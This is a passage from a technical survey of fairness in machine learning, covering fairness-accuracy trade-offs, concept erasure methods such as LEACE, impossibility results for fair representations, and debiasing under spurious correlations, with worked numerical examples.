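η(x) > ½ + λ(α(x) − P(A = 1)).

If the unconstrained classifier favours the group A = 1, λ is positive and grows as the permitted gap shrinks. The constrained classifier then applies a higher threshold to inputs that probably come from the favoured group and a lower one to other inputs. If the input includes A, the formula reduces to one fixed threshold per group.

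Moving a threshold reverses some decisions, and each reversal adds |2η(x) − 1| errors on average. Reversing a decision about someone with a 52% chance of being positive adds 0.04 errors, and at 95% it adds 0.90. The optimal classifier starts with the reversals that add the fewest errors, so the curve is convex, as in the Adult results, and the first reductions in the parity gap add the fewest errors. In the running example, the image determines the digit, so every reversal adds one error. The curve is a straight line from no errors at a gap of 0.90 to a 45% error rate at a gap of zero.

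Menon and Williamson show that the number of errors added by requiring equal prediction rates depends on how closely η and α align. In one example, x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the target is positive when x is above 0, and the attribute is 1 when x is above some value t. With t = 0, the attribute and the target coincide, and exact parity forces an error rate of 50%. With t = 0.5, the error rate is 17%. Their analysis assumes that η and α are known and covers attributes with two values. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) gives the optimal classifiers for any chosen limit on the parity gap and extends them to attributes with more values and to cases where one type of error counts more than the other.

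Such a curve can slope even when the target and the attribute are uncorrelated. Suppose two equally large groups both have a base rate of 40%. In the first group, every person has a 40% chance of being positive given the input. In the second, half the people have an 80% chance and the other half have none. The most accurate classifier accepts nobody from the first group and half of the second, with an overall error rate of 25%. Equalising the acceptance rates with the fewest added errors means accepting half of the first group at random, which raises the error rate to 30%. The base-rate gap is zero, so the Zhao–Gordon bound is also zero. The extra errors arise because the input is more informative about the second group than about the first.

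In principle, removing the attribute from a representation loses no more accuracy than correcting the final predictions, provided the target is known in advance. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) proves that the two trade-off curves coincide when total variation measures how much the representation reveals about the group. A classifier's output can itself serve as the representation, with a total variation equal to the parity gap. Conversely, the best classifier computed from any representation has a parity gap no larger than the representation's total variation. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* reaches a matching result by constructing representations that satisfy demographic parity and lose no accuracy compared with the best classifier that satisfies it. The only unavoidable loss of accuracy is therefore the one parity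 itself requires, and any further loss comes from the training method.

### Estimating the curve from data

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, show that locating the curve does not require a good predictor for each individual. They prove that, for almost any payoffs a decision-maker gets from right and wrong decisions, every optimal rule applies a threshold in each group to a person's probability of success. For demographic parity, the rule accepts people above the threshold. Other fairness measures account for the fact that a decision can help some people and harm others, such as a treatment that saves the sick but has severe side effects for the healthy. For these measures, the optimal rule in one of the groups may accept people *below* a threshold.

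The position of the curve then depends only on the chosen payoffs, the fairness measure, and how the success probabilities are distributed within each group. To find the curve, Wilms and Heitz try every pair of thresholds on a fine grid and keep the pairs that no other pair beats on both payoff and fairness. The trade-off can come from different base rates or from inputs that are more informative about one group, since both affect these distributions. The theorem assumes that the rule may differ between groups and that a single score measures fairness, so it doesn't cover equalized odds, which involves two error rates.

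On the Adult data, Wilms and Heitz trained a logistic regression without sex as an input and then tried 100 × 100 pairs of thresholds for men and women. The resulting curve was better than that of PF-SMG, an existing training method that makes its decisions without access to sex. But when they separated PF-SMG's decisions by sex, at a parity gap of 0.05, they found that it had in effect applied different thresholds to the two groups. The other features evidently revealed enough about sex to make this possible. They point out that if group-specific thresholds count as discrimination, it is legally unclear how to treat a model that arrives at them without ever receiving the attribute.

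Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the curve without using the inputs at all. They need only each example's group and its soft label, which is the probability that the example is positive. For demographic parity the method works as follows:

1. Use one part of the sample to estimate the groups' shares of the population, p₀ and p₁.
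2. For a given λ, set the threshold to ½ − λ/(2p₀) in the group A = 0 and to ½ + λ/(2p₁) in the group A = 1.
3. Use the rest of the sample to estimate the error rate and the parity gap. An example with a soft label of 0.7 counts as 0.3 errors if it passes the threshold and as 0.7 if it doesn't.
4. Change λ and repeat, narrowing the search towards a parity gap of zero.

Sharma and colleagues prove that, for any fixed λ, these estimates converge to the true values as the sample grows. The proof assumes that the soft labels are exact, that they vary continuously, and that the classifier may use the group. The running example violates the second assumption because its soft labels are all 0 or 1. Every threshold between those values gives the same decisions, so only random choices among tied examples can trace the curve. The proof also does not yet cover the search in the last step, which chooses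 each new λ from earlier results.

Sharma and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, on Adult, and on CIFAR-10H, a set of images whose soft labels are averages of individual labels. Their estimated curve lay below the error rates of three of the four competing methods. The fourth, MIFPO, from *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*, had an even lower curve in nearly all the comparisons for demographic parity. Sharma and colleagues explain that MIFPO optimises a different lower bound, which may not be achievable. For Adult, they took soft labels from a logistic regression model, so their estimated curve is the true limit only to the extent that the model's probabilities are correct.

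A network can also learn features that make the trade-off easier to adjust later. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) calculate how much accuracy a trained model regains from relaxing the parity requirement. The gain is the sum of |2η − 1| over the decisions that change back, so accuracy rises fastest when many examples lie close to the boundary of the fairest classifier. They train a network to place examples there, and on real data sets it matched methods that need retraining for each level of fairness. Like the other threshold results, theirs assumes that the classifier uses group membership as an input and that the probabilities vary continuously. They consider it an open problem to fully characterise the trade-off for demographic parity in classification.

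### Trade-offs that do not come from correlation

Irreducible uncertainty in one subgroup can limit fairness regardless of base rates, even when the target and the attribute are independent. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) measures unfairness as the ratio of a rule's average loss outside a subgroup to its average loss inside it. If even the best possible rule has an average loss of c in the subgroup, then any rule with equal average losses inside and outside the subgroup must have an overall loss of at least c. Suppose a medical test is inherently unreliable for 10% of patients, so that the best rule is wrong about 20% of them and about nobody else. The best overall error rate is 2%, but equalizing the error rates raises it to at least 20%, because equality is possible only if the rule also makes mistakes about the other patients.

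This result concerns equality of errors or other costs, so it does not strengthen the case against demographic parity. Than notes that demographic parity fits the same framework if every positive prediction counts as a cost. But then a rule that never predicts positive has no cost, so the theorem does not apply, because it requires even the best rule to have some cost.

Than identifies two further causes: limited training samples and the choice of model. With limited samples, any learning method faces some distribution for which the expected ratio is at least ¼, even when a perfect rule exists and the labels contain no noise. This bound uses a version of the ratio that stops very small costs from dominating. Than presents the result as unavoidable disparity, but equal costs give a ratio of 1, which also satisfies the bound. The result rules out a guarantee of near-zero error more clearly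 than it rules out equality. As for the choice of model, if no model of the chosen type can represent an accurate rule for some subgroup, more data will not remove that subgroup's errors.

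## Mathematical results: erasing an attribute when the later task is unknown

The limits in the last two sections assume a known target, but sometimes the person removing the attribute does not know what others will later predict. A hospital might want to share its X-rays as embeddings, the lists of numbers that a pretrained model computes from each image, because they take less storage than the scans and less computation to train on. As He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, the embeddings may also reveal private facts, such as whether a patient has had a chest tube. If the hospital could erase that information before sharing, it would not have to trust every recipient to ignore it. Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, describe the same need for a company that supplies text representations to customers and wants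 to hide the writers' gender or race.

With no known target to preserve, concept erasure tries to remove the attribute A while keeping as much other information about the input X as possible. It looks for a representation Z with high mutual information I(Z;X) and with I(Z;A) at or near zero. The eraser computes Z from X alone, so it also works for people whose attribute is unrecorded.

### When anything useful can be released

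Information theorists call I(Z;A) = 0 perfect privacy. For data X with finitely many values, *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2017) and *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) give the exact condition for a Z to exist that is independent of A but not of X. The condition uses a matrix with one column for each value of X, which lists the probability of each attribute value given that value of X. Such a Z exists if and only if the columns are linearly dependent, meaning that some column is a weighted sum of the others. Shkel and colleagues give the same condition for a Z computed from the target, with the target in place of X.

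Suppose the data consist only of a digit's shape, and there are three digits:

| | Zero | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that A = 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Probability that A = 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

The last column is the average of the first two, so the condition holds. If half the images are twos and the rest are split equally between zeros and ones, Z can record whether the digit is a two. The twos are split equally between the two colours, and so are the other images taken together. Z is therefore independent of colour, but it contains one of the 1.5 bits of information about the digit.

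Without the twos, the columns are (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95), and neither is a multiple of the other. This is the earlier case of a model that uses only shape, where nothing useful can stay independent of colour.

Calmon and colleagues show how to build a useful Z whenever the columns are dependent. In that case, some function f of the data averages zero within every group without being zero everywhere. Z is the result of a coin flip for each example, with probability ½ + c·f(x) of heads, where c is small enough to keep the probability between 0 and 1. This probability averages ½ within every group, so Z is independent of A, but it still depends on x. In the three-digit example, f can be 1 for zeros and ones and −1 for twos. With c = ½, the coin always lands heads for zeros and ones and tails for twos, which gives the same Z as before.

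Rassouli and Gündüz compute the most information that any Z can keep under perfect privacy. Each value of Z implies a distribution over the data, and each of these distributions must give the attribute the same probabilities as in the whole population. The permitted distributions form a polytope. The best Z uses only the distributions at the polytope's corners, so a linear program can find this Z. In their example with a two-valued attribute and four data values, Z can keep 0.91 of the 1.75 bits.

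As with targets, the condition always holds when the data have more possible values than the attribute, as long as the number of values is finite. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that if A and X are instead jointly normal and correlated, nothing useful can be computed from X alone without revealing something about A.

The condition also does not specify what the surviving information is about. In the three-digit example, Z separates twos from the rest but cannot separate zeros from ones, which is the distinction associated with colour. The same question arises when many records are released together. Calmon and colleagues show that a larger batch permits a better ratio of useful to private information, even where perfect privacy is impossible for a single record. In the running example, with two digits and 5% conflicting images, announcing whether a batch of 20 images contains an even number of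 ones gives one bit about the digits and only about 0.01 bits about the colours, but it hardly helps anyone classify a particular image.

### The erasure funnel

Chowdhury and colleagues give an upper limit on what perfect erasure can keep:

I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A).

This is the earlier bound on target information under exact removal, with the target replaced by the whole input, and the same proof applies.

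If some leakage is acceptable, the question becomes how little information about A a representation can reveal while keeping at least u bits about X. Chowdhury and colleagues call this minimum, ε(u), the erasure funnel. Calmon and colleagues, who had called it the privacy funnel, proved that

max(0, u − H(X|A)) ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(A;X)/H(X).

The lower bound is the earlier inequality, rearranged to allow for leakage. A crude method achieves the upper bound by releasing the full data for a randomly chosen share u/H(X) of the examples and a blank for the rest. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the upper bound as the minimum leakage when erasure is imperfect, but a better method can leak less.

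Calmon and colleagues give an example at each extreme. If X consists of the attribute A and an independent part W, releasing W keeps all H(X|A) bits and reveals nothing about A. If X is a function of A, every bit about X is also a bit about A, and the two bounds coincide at ε(u) = u.

### Building a perfect erasure function

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the data X, the attribute A and Z each have finitely many values, and that X has more values than A. They defend the finiteness assumption by citing English word embeddings, since there are finitely many words. They also assume that the groups have disjoint supports, meaning that no data value occurs in more than one group. X then determines the group, so the eraser can treat each group differently. The three-digit example violates this assumption because every digit occurs in both colours. In that example, H(X|A) is 1.14 bits, but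 no Z independent of colour can keep more than 1 bit.

Suppose a dataset records only sex and occupation, with equally many men and women, and half of each sex are clerks and half are drivers. A map can pair each value for men with an equally common value for women and give both the same Z. Z then has the same distribution in both groups, so knowing Z does not help predict sex. Anyone who knows both Z and a person's sex can recover the occupation, so Z keeps H(X|A), which is one bit in this example. Chowdhury and colleagues call a map that reaches this limit a perfect erasure function.

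One-to-one matching fails when the groups' distributions are not reorderings of the same probabilities. In that case, Chowdhury and colleagues choose a distribution Q and randomly map each group's values to values of Z so that Z follows Q in every group. They look for the pairing of each group's distribution with Q, called a coupling, that has the lowest entropy, because it keeps the most information. Finding it exactly is computationally hard, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum. For Q, they try each group's own distribution and a candidate from a numerical search.

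Suppose three quarters of the women are clerks, while the men are still split equally between clerks and drivers. H(X|A) is now 0.91 bits. If Q is the men's distribution, male clerks get Z = 1 and male drivers get Z = 2. Two thirds of the female clerks get Z = 1, and all the other women get Z = 2. This Z keeps 0.66 of the 0.91 bits.

Chowdhury and colleagues state that the limit is out of reach when the distributions differ. Their argument covers only deterministic erasers, however, and a random eraser with more output values can reach it. The interval construction from the functional representation lemma gives three values here:

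| Value of Z | Share of each sex | Men with this value | Women with this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Clerks | Clerks |
| 2 | 25% | Drivers | Clerks |
| 3 | 25% | Drivers | Drivers |

Each value of Z is as common among men as among women, and Z and sex together determine the occupation, so Z keeps all 0.91 bits. The same construction works for any groups with disjoint supports. The funnel's lower bound is then exact for every u, because choosing at random between this Z and the full data achieves the other points on the line.

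### Why the target may not survive

In the example with equal distributions, there are two ways to match the groups. One pairs clerks with clerks. The other pairs male clerks with female drivers, and the resulting Z contains no information about occupation, even though occupation was independent of sex. Both versions keep one bit about X, so I(Z;X) is the same for both. He and colleagues describe the second version using two independent bits. They note that another weakness is that anyone who later learns the task label can combine it with Z to work out the attribute.

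In the running example, only the bad matching is available. Images with A = 0 are 95% zeros and 5% ones, and images with A = 1 are the reverse. Matching equally common values therefore pairs the zeros of one colour with the ones of the other, and Z records only whether an image is aligned or conflicting. If the images contain nothing except digit and colour, the options compare as follows, in bits:

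| What Z contains | About the input | About colour | About the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned or conflicting | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-valued Z from the interval construction | 0.29 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Digit only | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |

The first Z is a perfect erasure function, but it is useless for recognising digits because half of the aligned images and half of the conflicting ones are zeros. The second Z keeps no more information about the input, but some of that information is about the digit. Maximising I(Z;X) therefore does not favour the second Z over the first.

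Real images contain far more than a digit and a colour, so I(Z;X) is even less informative about the target. If each image also held 1,000 bits of detail about paper and pen strokes, unrelated to digit or colour, a perfectly erased Z could keep all of them and still contain no information about the digit. Li and colleagues' bound still limits the information about the target to H(Y|A), however large H(X|A) is.

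Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, approach the same limit by training an encoder that computes Z and a decoder that reconstructs X from Z and the attribute A. They prove that if the reconstruction is exact and Z is independent of A, Z keeps all H(X|A) bits. Their theory assumes that A and some independent content U together determine X. They acknowledge that if U and A are entangled, no method can perfectly preserve one and erase the other.

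But even when this assumption holds, Z can lose the target. In the running example, U can be the bit that records whether an image is aligned, because this bit is independent of colour and, together with colour, determines the digit. A Z that contains only this bit is perfect by the theorem's standard.

### Linear erasure

A more modest aim is to hide the attribute only from linear predictors, which add up the features with fixed weights. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear predictor of the attribute can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every group has the same mean feature vector. Convex losses include the one that logistic regression minimises.

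Equal means suffice because, by Jensen's inequality, replacing each prediction with its group's average cannot increase the expected value of a convex loss. A linear predictor's average over a group is its prediction at the group's mean, so if the means are equal, the replacement is a constant guess. Conversely, if the means differ, logistic regression can improve on a constant guess by giving some weight to the difference.

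The LEACE method equalises the means in three steps:

1. Transform the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
2. Remove every direction in which they covary with the attribute. For a two-valued attribute, there is at most one.
3. Reverse the first transformation.

Belrose and colleagues prove that this map changes the features least, in mean squared distance, of all the affine maps that equalise the means. Constructing it requires no knowledge of the later task.

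Suppose the features in the running example are shape, coded −1 for a zero and 1 for a one, and colour, coded −1 for A = 0 and 1 for A = 1. LEACE replaces them with one number, shape minus 0.9 times colour:

| Image | Share of images | Value after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, A = 0 | 47.5% | −0.1 |
| One, A = 0 | 2.5% | 1.9 |
| Zero, A = 1 | 2.5% | −1.9 |
| One, A = 1 | 47.5% | 0.1 |

The average is zero for both colours, so a logistic regression trained to predict colour does no better than a constant. But the four values are all different, so a nonlinear predictor can recover the colour exactly. I(Z;A) is still one bit, so LEACE has removed no information about colour.

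Even the rule "A = 1 if the value is above zero" gets the colour right 95% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only convex losses, because the number of errors is not a convex loss. Predicting the digit with the same cut-off gives no errors but a demographic parity gap of 90 points. Belrose and colleagues list statistical parity for linear classifiers among the consequences of equal means, but this is parity of average scores. Decisions made by applying a cut-off to those scores can still differ between groups.

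LEACE can therefore preserve far more about the digit than exact removal could, but the digit becomes harder to read. The distance between aligned zeros and aligned ones has shrunk from 2 to 0.2, so a little noise can make them overlap. He and colleagues quantify this effect for scores with normally distributed noise. Let Δ be the distance between the two digits within a colour, in standard deviations, and β the difference between the colours in the share of ones. The probability that a random aligned one scores higher than a random aligned zero is then

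Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Without the shift that erasure causes, it would be Φ(Δ/√2). With β = 0.9 and Δ = 3, the probability falls from 98% to 58%, and about 90% of all comparisons between a one and a zero are of this kind.

He and colleagues also prove that, when the target and the attribute are associated, erasure cannot equalise the attribute groups' means both overall and among examples with the same target unless it also removes the linear signal about the target. Suppose a linear score's average differs between digits but not between colours within a digit. Because one colour has more ones than the other, the score's overall average would differ between the colours, but linear erasure makes those averages equal. A linear score that still separates the digits after erasure must therefore vary with colour among images of the same digit. In the table,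 ones have the value 0.1 in one colour and 1.9 in the other.

Their alternative equalises the means separately for each value of the target. In the running example, this would leave only the digit, so colour would be predictable only as far as the digit predicts it. But fitting this eraser requires target labels, so the task has to be known before erasing.

Whether linear erasure is enough depends on what kind of predictor will use the representation. Belrose and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks encode features in linear subspaces, and suggest that nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary for deep networks. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) object in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that nonlinear predictors can still recover the attribute, and consider nonlinear erasure largely an open problem. Nonlinear erasure also tends to remove more useful information, a loss that Akbari, Afshari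 and Boddeti (2026) track in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*.

### No fixed representation is fair for every task

The most ambitious goal of erasure is a representation, Z, that makes any classifier trained on it fair. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that this is impossible. The paper requires protection even against a malicious user, so every classifier that can be computed from Z has to be fair.

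The first result is that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity for every population. Take any classifier that uses a non-constant Z to accept some people and reject others. It must accept someone in one group and reject someone in the other. If a population is made up half of people like the first and half of people like the second, the parity gap is 100 points.

For example, the bit that records whether an image is aligned is independent of colour in the training data, but it identifies colour perfectly in a population where all red images are aligned and all green ones are conflicting. The theorem allows populations as contrived as this one, and it doesn't quantify the harm from a modest shift. Some less contrived shifts are also harmful. The three-valued Z, for instance, is no longer independent of colour on an ordinary balanced test set.

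Lechner and colleagues argue that shifts in the data are normal in practice. A designer might build a representation from 10,000 people in one group and 20,000 in the other, while a bank branch that uses it has 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. The mix of applicants also changes between universities, programmes and years.

Equalized odds is harder to guarantee, because it depends on the target as well as the population. Lechner and colleagues consider two different tasks on the same population, where the groups' base rates differ for at least one task. They prove that no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and also guarantee equalized odds for every classifier on both. The proof has three steps:

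1. If Z allows perfect accuracy on both tasks, a user can compute both true labels, Y₁ and Y₂, from it.
2. A malicious user could therefore submit Y₂ as a prediction of Y₁, or Y₁ as a prediction of Y₂. Both would have to satisfy equalized odds.
3. Together, these requirements force the four combinations of Y₁ and Y₂ to occur in the same proportions in both groups. The base rates would then be equal for both tasks, which contradicts the assumption.

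The theorem as stated omits one exception, the case where Y₂ is always the opposite of Y₁. Using either label to predict the other then gives the wrong answer every time in both groups, so equalized odds holds whatever the base rates are.

Suppose the second task in the running example is to predict whether a digit has thick strokes, and thickness is unrelated to digit and colour. A representation containing both digit and thickness allows perfect accuracy on both tasks. But someone supposedly predicting thickness could output the digit instead. Among thick digits, the rate of positive predictions would then be 95% for one colour and 5% for the other.

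Someone who used the same representation for the stated task would not have this problem, because perfect predictions satisfy equalized odds on both tasks. The impossibility comes from requiring every classifier to be fair, including those that ignore their stated task. *Fair Representation* (2021) offers weaker guarantees for unknown tasks, using approximate versions of several fairness criteria, and finds that all of the criteria can hold exactly only when the base rates are equal.

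These theorems do not rule out fairness for one known task on one fixed population. Lechner and colleagues accept that demographic parity is achievable when the designer knows the population, and exact removal on that population guarantees it. For a single known task, a Z that contains only the target satisfies equalized odds with no errors, even if the population changes. Lechner and colleagues doubt that a population ever stays fixed across all the tasks people might use a representation for, but this objection is weaker when there is only one task.

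The limits on accuracy under exact removal apply even when the task and the population are known. A Z that contains only the target avoids those limits, but a model must learn the target to produce it, using training data in which the attribute predicts the target almost as well.

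## What the data must contain for attribute and target to be told apart

Suppose the running example contained no conflicting images. The training set would then consist of 5,000 images of a red 0, labelled 0, and 5,000 images of a green 1, labelled 1. The label could represent the digit, with the colours matching it only because of how someone collected the images, or it could represent the colour, with the digits matching it for the same reason. The training set is identical in both cases, so an algorithm that receives nothing else must produce the same classifier in both or, if it makes random choices, the same classifiers with the same probabilities.

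But the correct label for every conflicting image differs between the two worlds. A green zero, for example, should be labeled 0 in the first world and 1 in the second. A classifier that labels a share c of the conflicting images correctly in one world therefore labels 1 − c of them correctly in the other, so no algorithm can guarantee more than 50% accuracy on these images in both worlds. On a balanced test set, where half the images conflict, it can guarantee at most 75%, even if it gets every aligned image right.

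In practice, neural networks tend to rely on whichever feature is easier to learn. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, tested this with images that join a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In the training data, zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, and the label was meant to depend on the photograph. On test data without the correlation, an ordinary network and two debiasing methods all scored no better than 50%. One of these methods focuses training on the group with the highest loss, and the other on examples that a first model got wrong. Neither could help because, with a complete correlation, the training data contain no group or example for which the digit predicts the wrong label.

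Recording the attribute doesn't help either when each colour goes with one digit, because the column of attribute labels is then a copy of the column of target labels. Telling an algorithm to predict one without relying on the other is therefore meaningless. A person knows from outside the data that colour means hue, not shape, and can use that knowledge to convert the images to grey.

An assumption built into the model can also help it tell the attribute and target apart. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) compares ordinary networks with networks that receive only the edges in an image, on labelled data in which a colour-related shortcut predicts the label perfectly. The edge-based networks did much better once the correlation was gone, because edge detection mostly suppresses colour. They would presumably have done badly if the label had named the colour. In *Let Samples Speak*,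 Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly object that debiasing methods which treat simple features as spurious fail if the task on coloured digits changes from naming the digit to naming the colour.

### The Universal-distribution condition

According to Li and colleagues, a method can remove extreme bias and still predict well only if there is a second joint distribution q over the image, the target and the attribute, which they call a Universal distribution. Each variable by itself must have the same distribution in q as in the training data, but H(Y|A) must be above zero in q. They claim that without such a q, no method can achieve the lowest I(Z;A) and the highest I(Z;Y) at once.

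Their proof starts from the earlier result that, under extreme bias, exact removal of the attribute also reduces I(Z;Y) to zero. Zero is not the maximum if some other method learns anything about the target. The argument is sound, but it concerns only the training distribution. It shows that no method can achieve both goals on extremely biased data, whether or not another distribution exists. A second distribution can help only if it supplies information for training, or if I(Z;A) and I(Z;Y) are defined on that distribution instead.

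The definition is also too weak. Drawing an image, a target and an attribute independently, each from its own distribution in the training data, gives a joint distribution that meets every requirement, because H(Y|A) then equals H(Y), which is above zero unless the target is constant. So a Universal distribution exists for practically every data set, even one whose labels name the colour. But a distribution built this way would be useless for learning, since a red zero would have the label 1 as often as the label 0.

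To be useful, q must keep the relation between images and labels, so that a 0 remains a 0 in any colour, but it must change the distribution of images. If the images are still only red 0s and green 1s with their correct labels, q is the training data again and H(Y|A) is still zero. The definition therefore has to allow new images, such as green 0s. Li and colleagues do this in practice when they train a filter on outside photographs to remove the attribute.

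With this repair, the condition is necessary, because if the attribute determined the target in every possible image, relying on one would always give the same answer as relying on the other. It is still not sufficient. If the labels name the digit, correctly labelled green 0s are possible, so the condition holds. But an algorithm trained only on red 0s and green 1s cannot infer from them that the labels name the digit.

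### What additional data can settle

Unlabelled images of green zeros and red ones show that colour and shape can vary separately, but not which of them the label refers to, because the same images could occur in either case. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* illustrates this. Ordinary networks that labelled new images and then trained on their own labels did not improve significantly, even though the correlation was absent from the new images. An ordinary network's own labels largely repeat the shortcut it has already learned. Training improved when an edge-based and a texture-based network labelled images for each other, because the edge-based network's labels did not follow the shortcut.

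Lee and colleagues use unlabelled images to find the competing rules and a few labels to choose between them. Their method, DivDis, has two stages:

1. Train one network with two or more outputs, each of which must predict the training labels. At the same time, penalise mutual information between the outputs' predictions on unlabelled images in which the correlation is weaker.
2. Find the unlabelled images on which the outputs disagree most, obtain the true labels of a few, and keep the output that gets the most right.

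On coloured digits, one output could learn shape and the other colour, and the label of a single green zero would be enough to choose between them. On images that joined digits with photographs, one label was enough to identify the better output, and accuracy rose from chance to over 75%.

Lee and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and removed every training image in which bird and background conflict. DivDis reached 82% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 35% for two independently trained networks. With four additional labels, it outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128. This result depends on the unlabelled images, because if they had the same complete correlation as the training data, two outputs that both predict well would agree on all of them.

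Attribute labels on new images can also make it possible to tell attribute and target apart. If the new images include both red and green zeros, labelled by colour, someone can use them to train a model to recognise colour as distinct from shape. The instruction not to use colour then has a definite meaning, even if nobody has labelled the digits in those images. Li and colleagues designed their filter for this case. The filter works only if the target differs from the attribute, and the designer must already know that it does.

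### Why H(Y|A) above zero is not enough

Overlap, which requires every combination of target and attribute to occur, is a stronger condition than H(Y|A) > 0, as the following training set shows:

| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5,000 | 500 |
| One | 0 | 4,500 |

Here H(Y|A) is 0.23 bits, not far below the 0.29 bits of the running example. The 500 green zeros show that colour alone doesn't determine the label. But the rules "1 if the image shows a one" and "1 if the image shows a one and is green" both fit all 10,000 images. They give different labels only for red ones, which the data do not contain. A model that learned the second rule would score 75% on a balanced test set because it would get every red one wrong.

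Ten digits and ten colours make a hundred combinations. A single conflicting combination makes H(Y|A) positive, even if 89 others are missing. A model might still generalise correctly to the missing combinations, since it may learn from a few examples that colour is irrelevant, but this depends on the model's assumptions and the data alone do not guarantee it.

In *DISCO*, Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2026) treat overlap as a basic assumption of any method that removes bias using observational data. In their example, a model can separate a waterbird from its background only if the data set contains some waterbirds on land, however few. If there are none, they consider debiasing generally impossible "without further guidance". Even when the population has overlap, a sample may not. If one image in a thousand shows a waterbird on land, a random sample of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of containing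 none.

### Independence among examples with the same target

Exact removal penalises the desired model even when the data contain conflicting examples, so the training method needs a different criterion. Requiring Z to be independent of A among examples with the same target does not penalise that model, and it guarantees equalized odds.

In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) train for this criterion with two adversaries. One tries to predict the attribute from Z among examples with Y = 0, the other among examples with Y = 1, and the main network learns to defeat both. They argue that the lower bound on errors under demographic parity then vanishes, but this is true only for a perfect predictor. A classifier with true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f in both groups has a parity gap of Δ|t − f|, where Δ is the base-rate gap, so the groups'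 error rates must sum to at least Δ(1 − |t − f|). This bound rises to Δ for a classifier that guesses, so the criterion allows accurate prediction but doesn't guarantee it.

Kavak and colleagues reach the same criterion from a causal argument. They assume that the target causes the input, as a disease causes marks on a scan, and that the recorded attributes cover every other route by which target and input are associated. Under these assumptions, they prove that if the prediction is independent of the attributes among cases with the same target, it does not depend on those other, biased routes. A constant prediction also meets the criterion, so they add an ordinary prediction loss.

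DISCO measures dependence by comparing distances between pairs of examples. If examples with similar attribute values also tend to receive similar predictions, the attribute and the predictions are dependent. The calculation gives more weight to examples with similar targets, so it also works for numerical targets and attributes. On FairFace, a set of face photographs with sex as the target and skin tone as the attribute, one version of DISCO raised accuracy on balanced data from 74% to 86%. The same network reached 90% when its training data were unbiased. On Waterbirds, the two versions of DISCO reached about 87%, while a competing method, CIRCE, reached 89%.

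Under extreme bias, the criterion places no restriction on a model that uses colour. If every zero is red, colour does not vary among the zeros, so any representation is independent of it there. The same holds for the ones. A model that detects only colour therefore satisfies the criterion on the training data, with zero penalty. If zeros can instead be red or orange and ones green or blue, the criterion prevents Z from distinguishing red from orange but still allows it to separate warm colours from cool ones, which is enough to tell the digits apart.

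When the conflicting share is small, the criterion excludes the colour-based model but relies on very few examples. Of the 5,000 zeros in the running example, 250 are green, but at ε = 0.005 only 25 are. If a classifier errs on 10% of all green zeros, an estimate of that error rate from 25 of them has a standard error of six percentage points.

The problem is worse within training batches, the small groups of examples from which a network learns at each step. At ε = 0.005, 53% of batches of 128 images contain no conflicting image, so the penalty cannot detect reliance on colour in those batches. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) found that a conditional penalty did worse in experiments than their theory suggested. They suspected this kind of instability was the cause, and additional tests supported their explanation.

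### Reweighting until target and attribute are independent

If a share ε of the examples is conflicting, the Kamiran and Calders weights are 0.25/((1 − ε)/2) = 1/(2(1 − ε)) for each aligned example and 0.25/(ε/2) = 1/(2ε) for each conflicting one.

Large weights make the results depend heavily on a few examples. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average of about the same precision. Here the weights of all n examples sum to n, and their squares sum to

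n(1 − ε)/(4(1 − ε)²) + nε/(4ε²) = n/(4ε(1 − ε)).

The effective sample size is therefore 4ε(1 − ε)n. For 10,000 images:

| Conflicting share | Weight of an aligned image | Weight of a conflicting image | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 0.53 | 10 | 1,900 |
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 100 | 199 |
| 0 | 0.50 | undefined | undefined |

When ε is small, the effective sample size is about four times the number of conflicting images, so adding aligned images hardly changes it. At ε = 0.05, adding 10,000 aligned images to the training set would raise the effective sample size only from 1,900 to about 1,950, while adding 500 conflicting ones would raise it to about 3,600.

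Reweighting also makes it possible to penalise attribute information without penalising the perfect predictor. In the weighted data, colour and digit are independent, so a Z that contains only the digit carries no information about colour. Makar and colleagues weight the examples and add a penalty on the difference between the groups' weighted distributions of Z. They prove that the weights alone remove the shortcut when data are unlimited, and add the penalty to reduce the variance that large weights cause.

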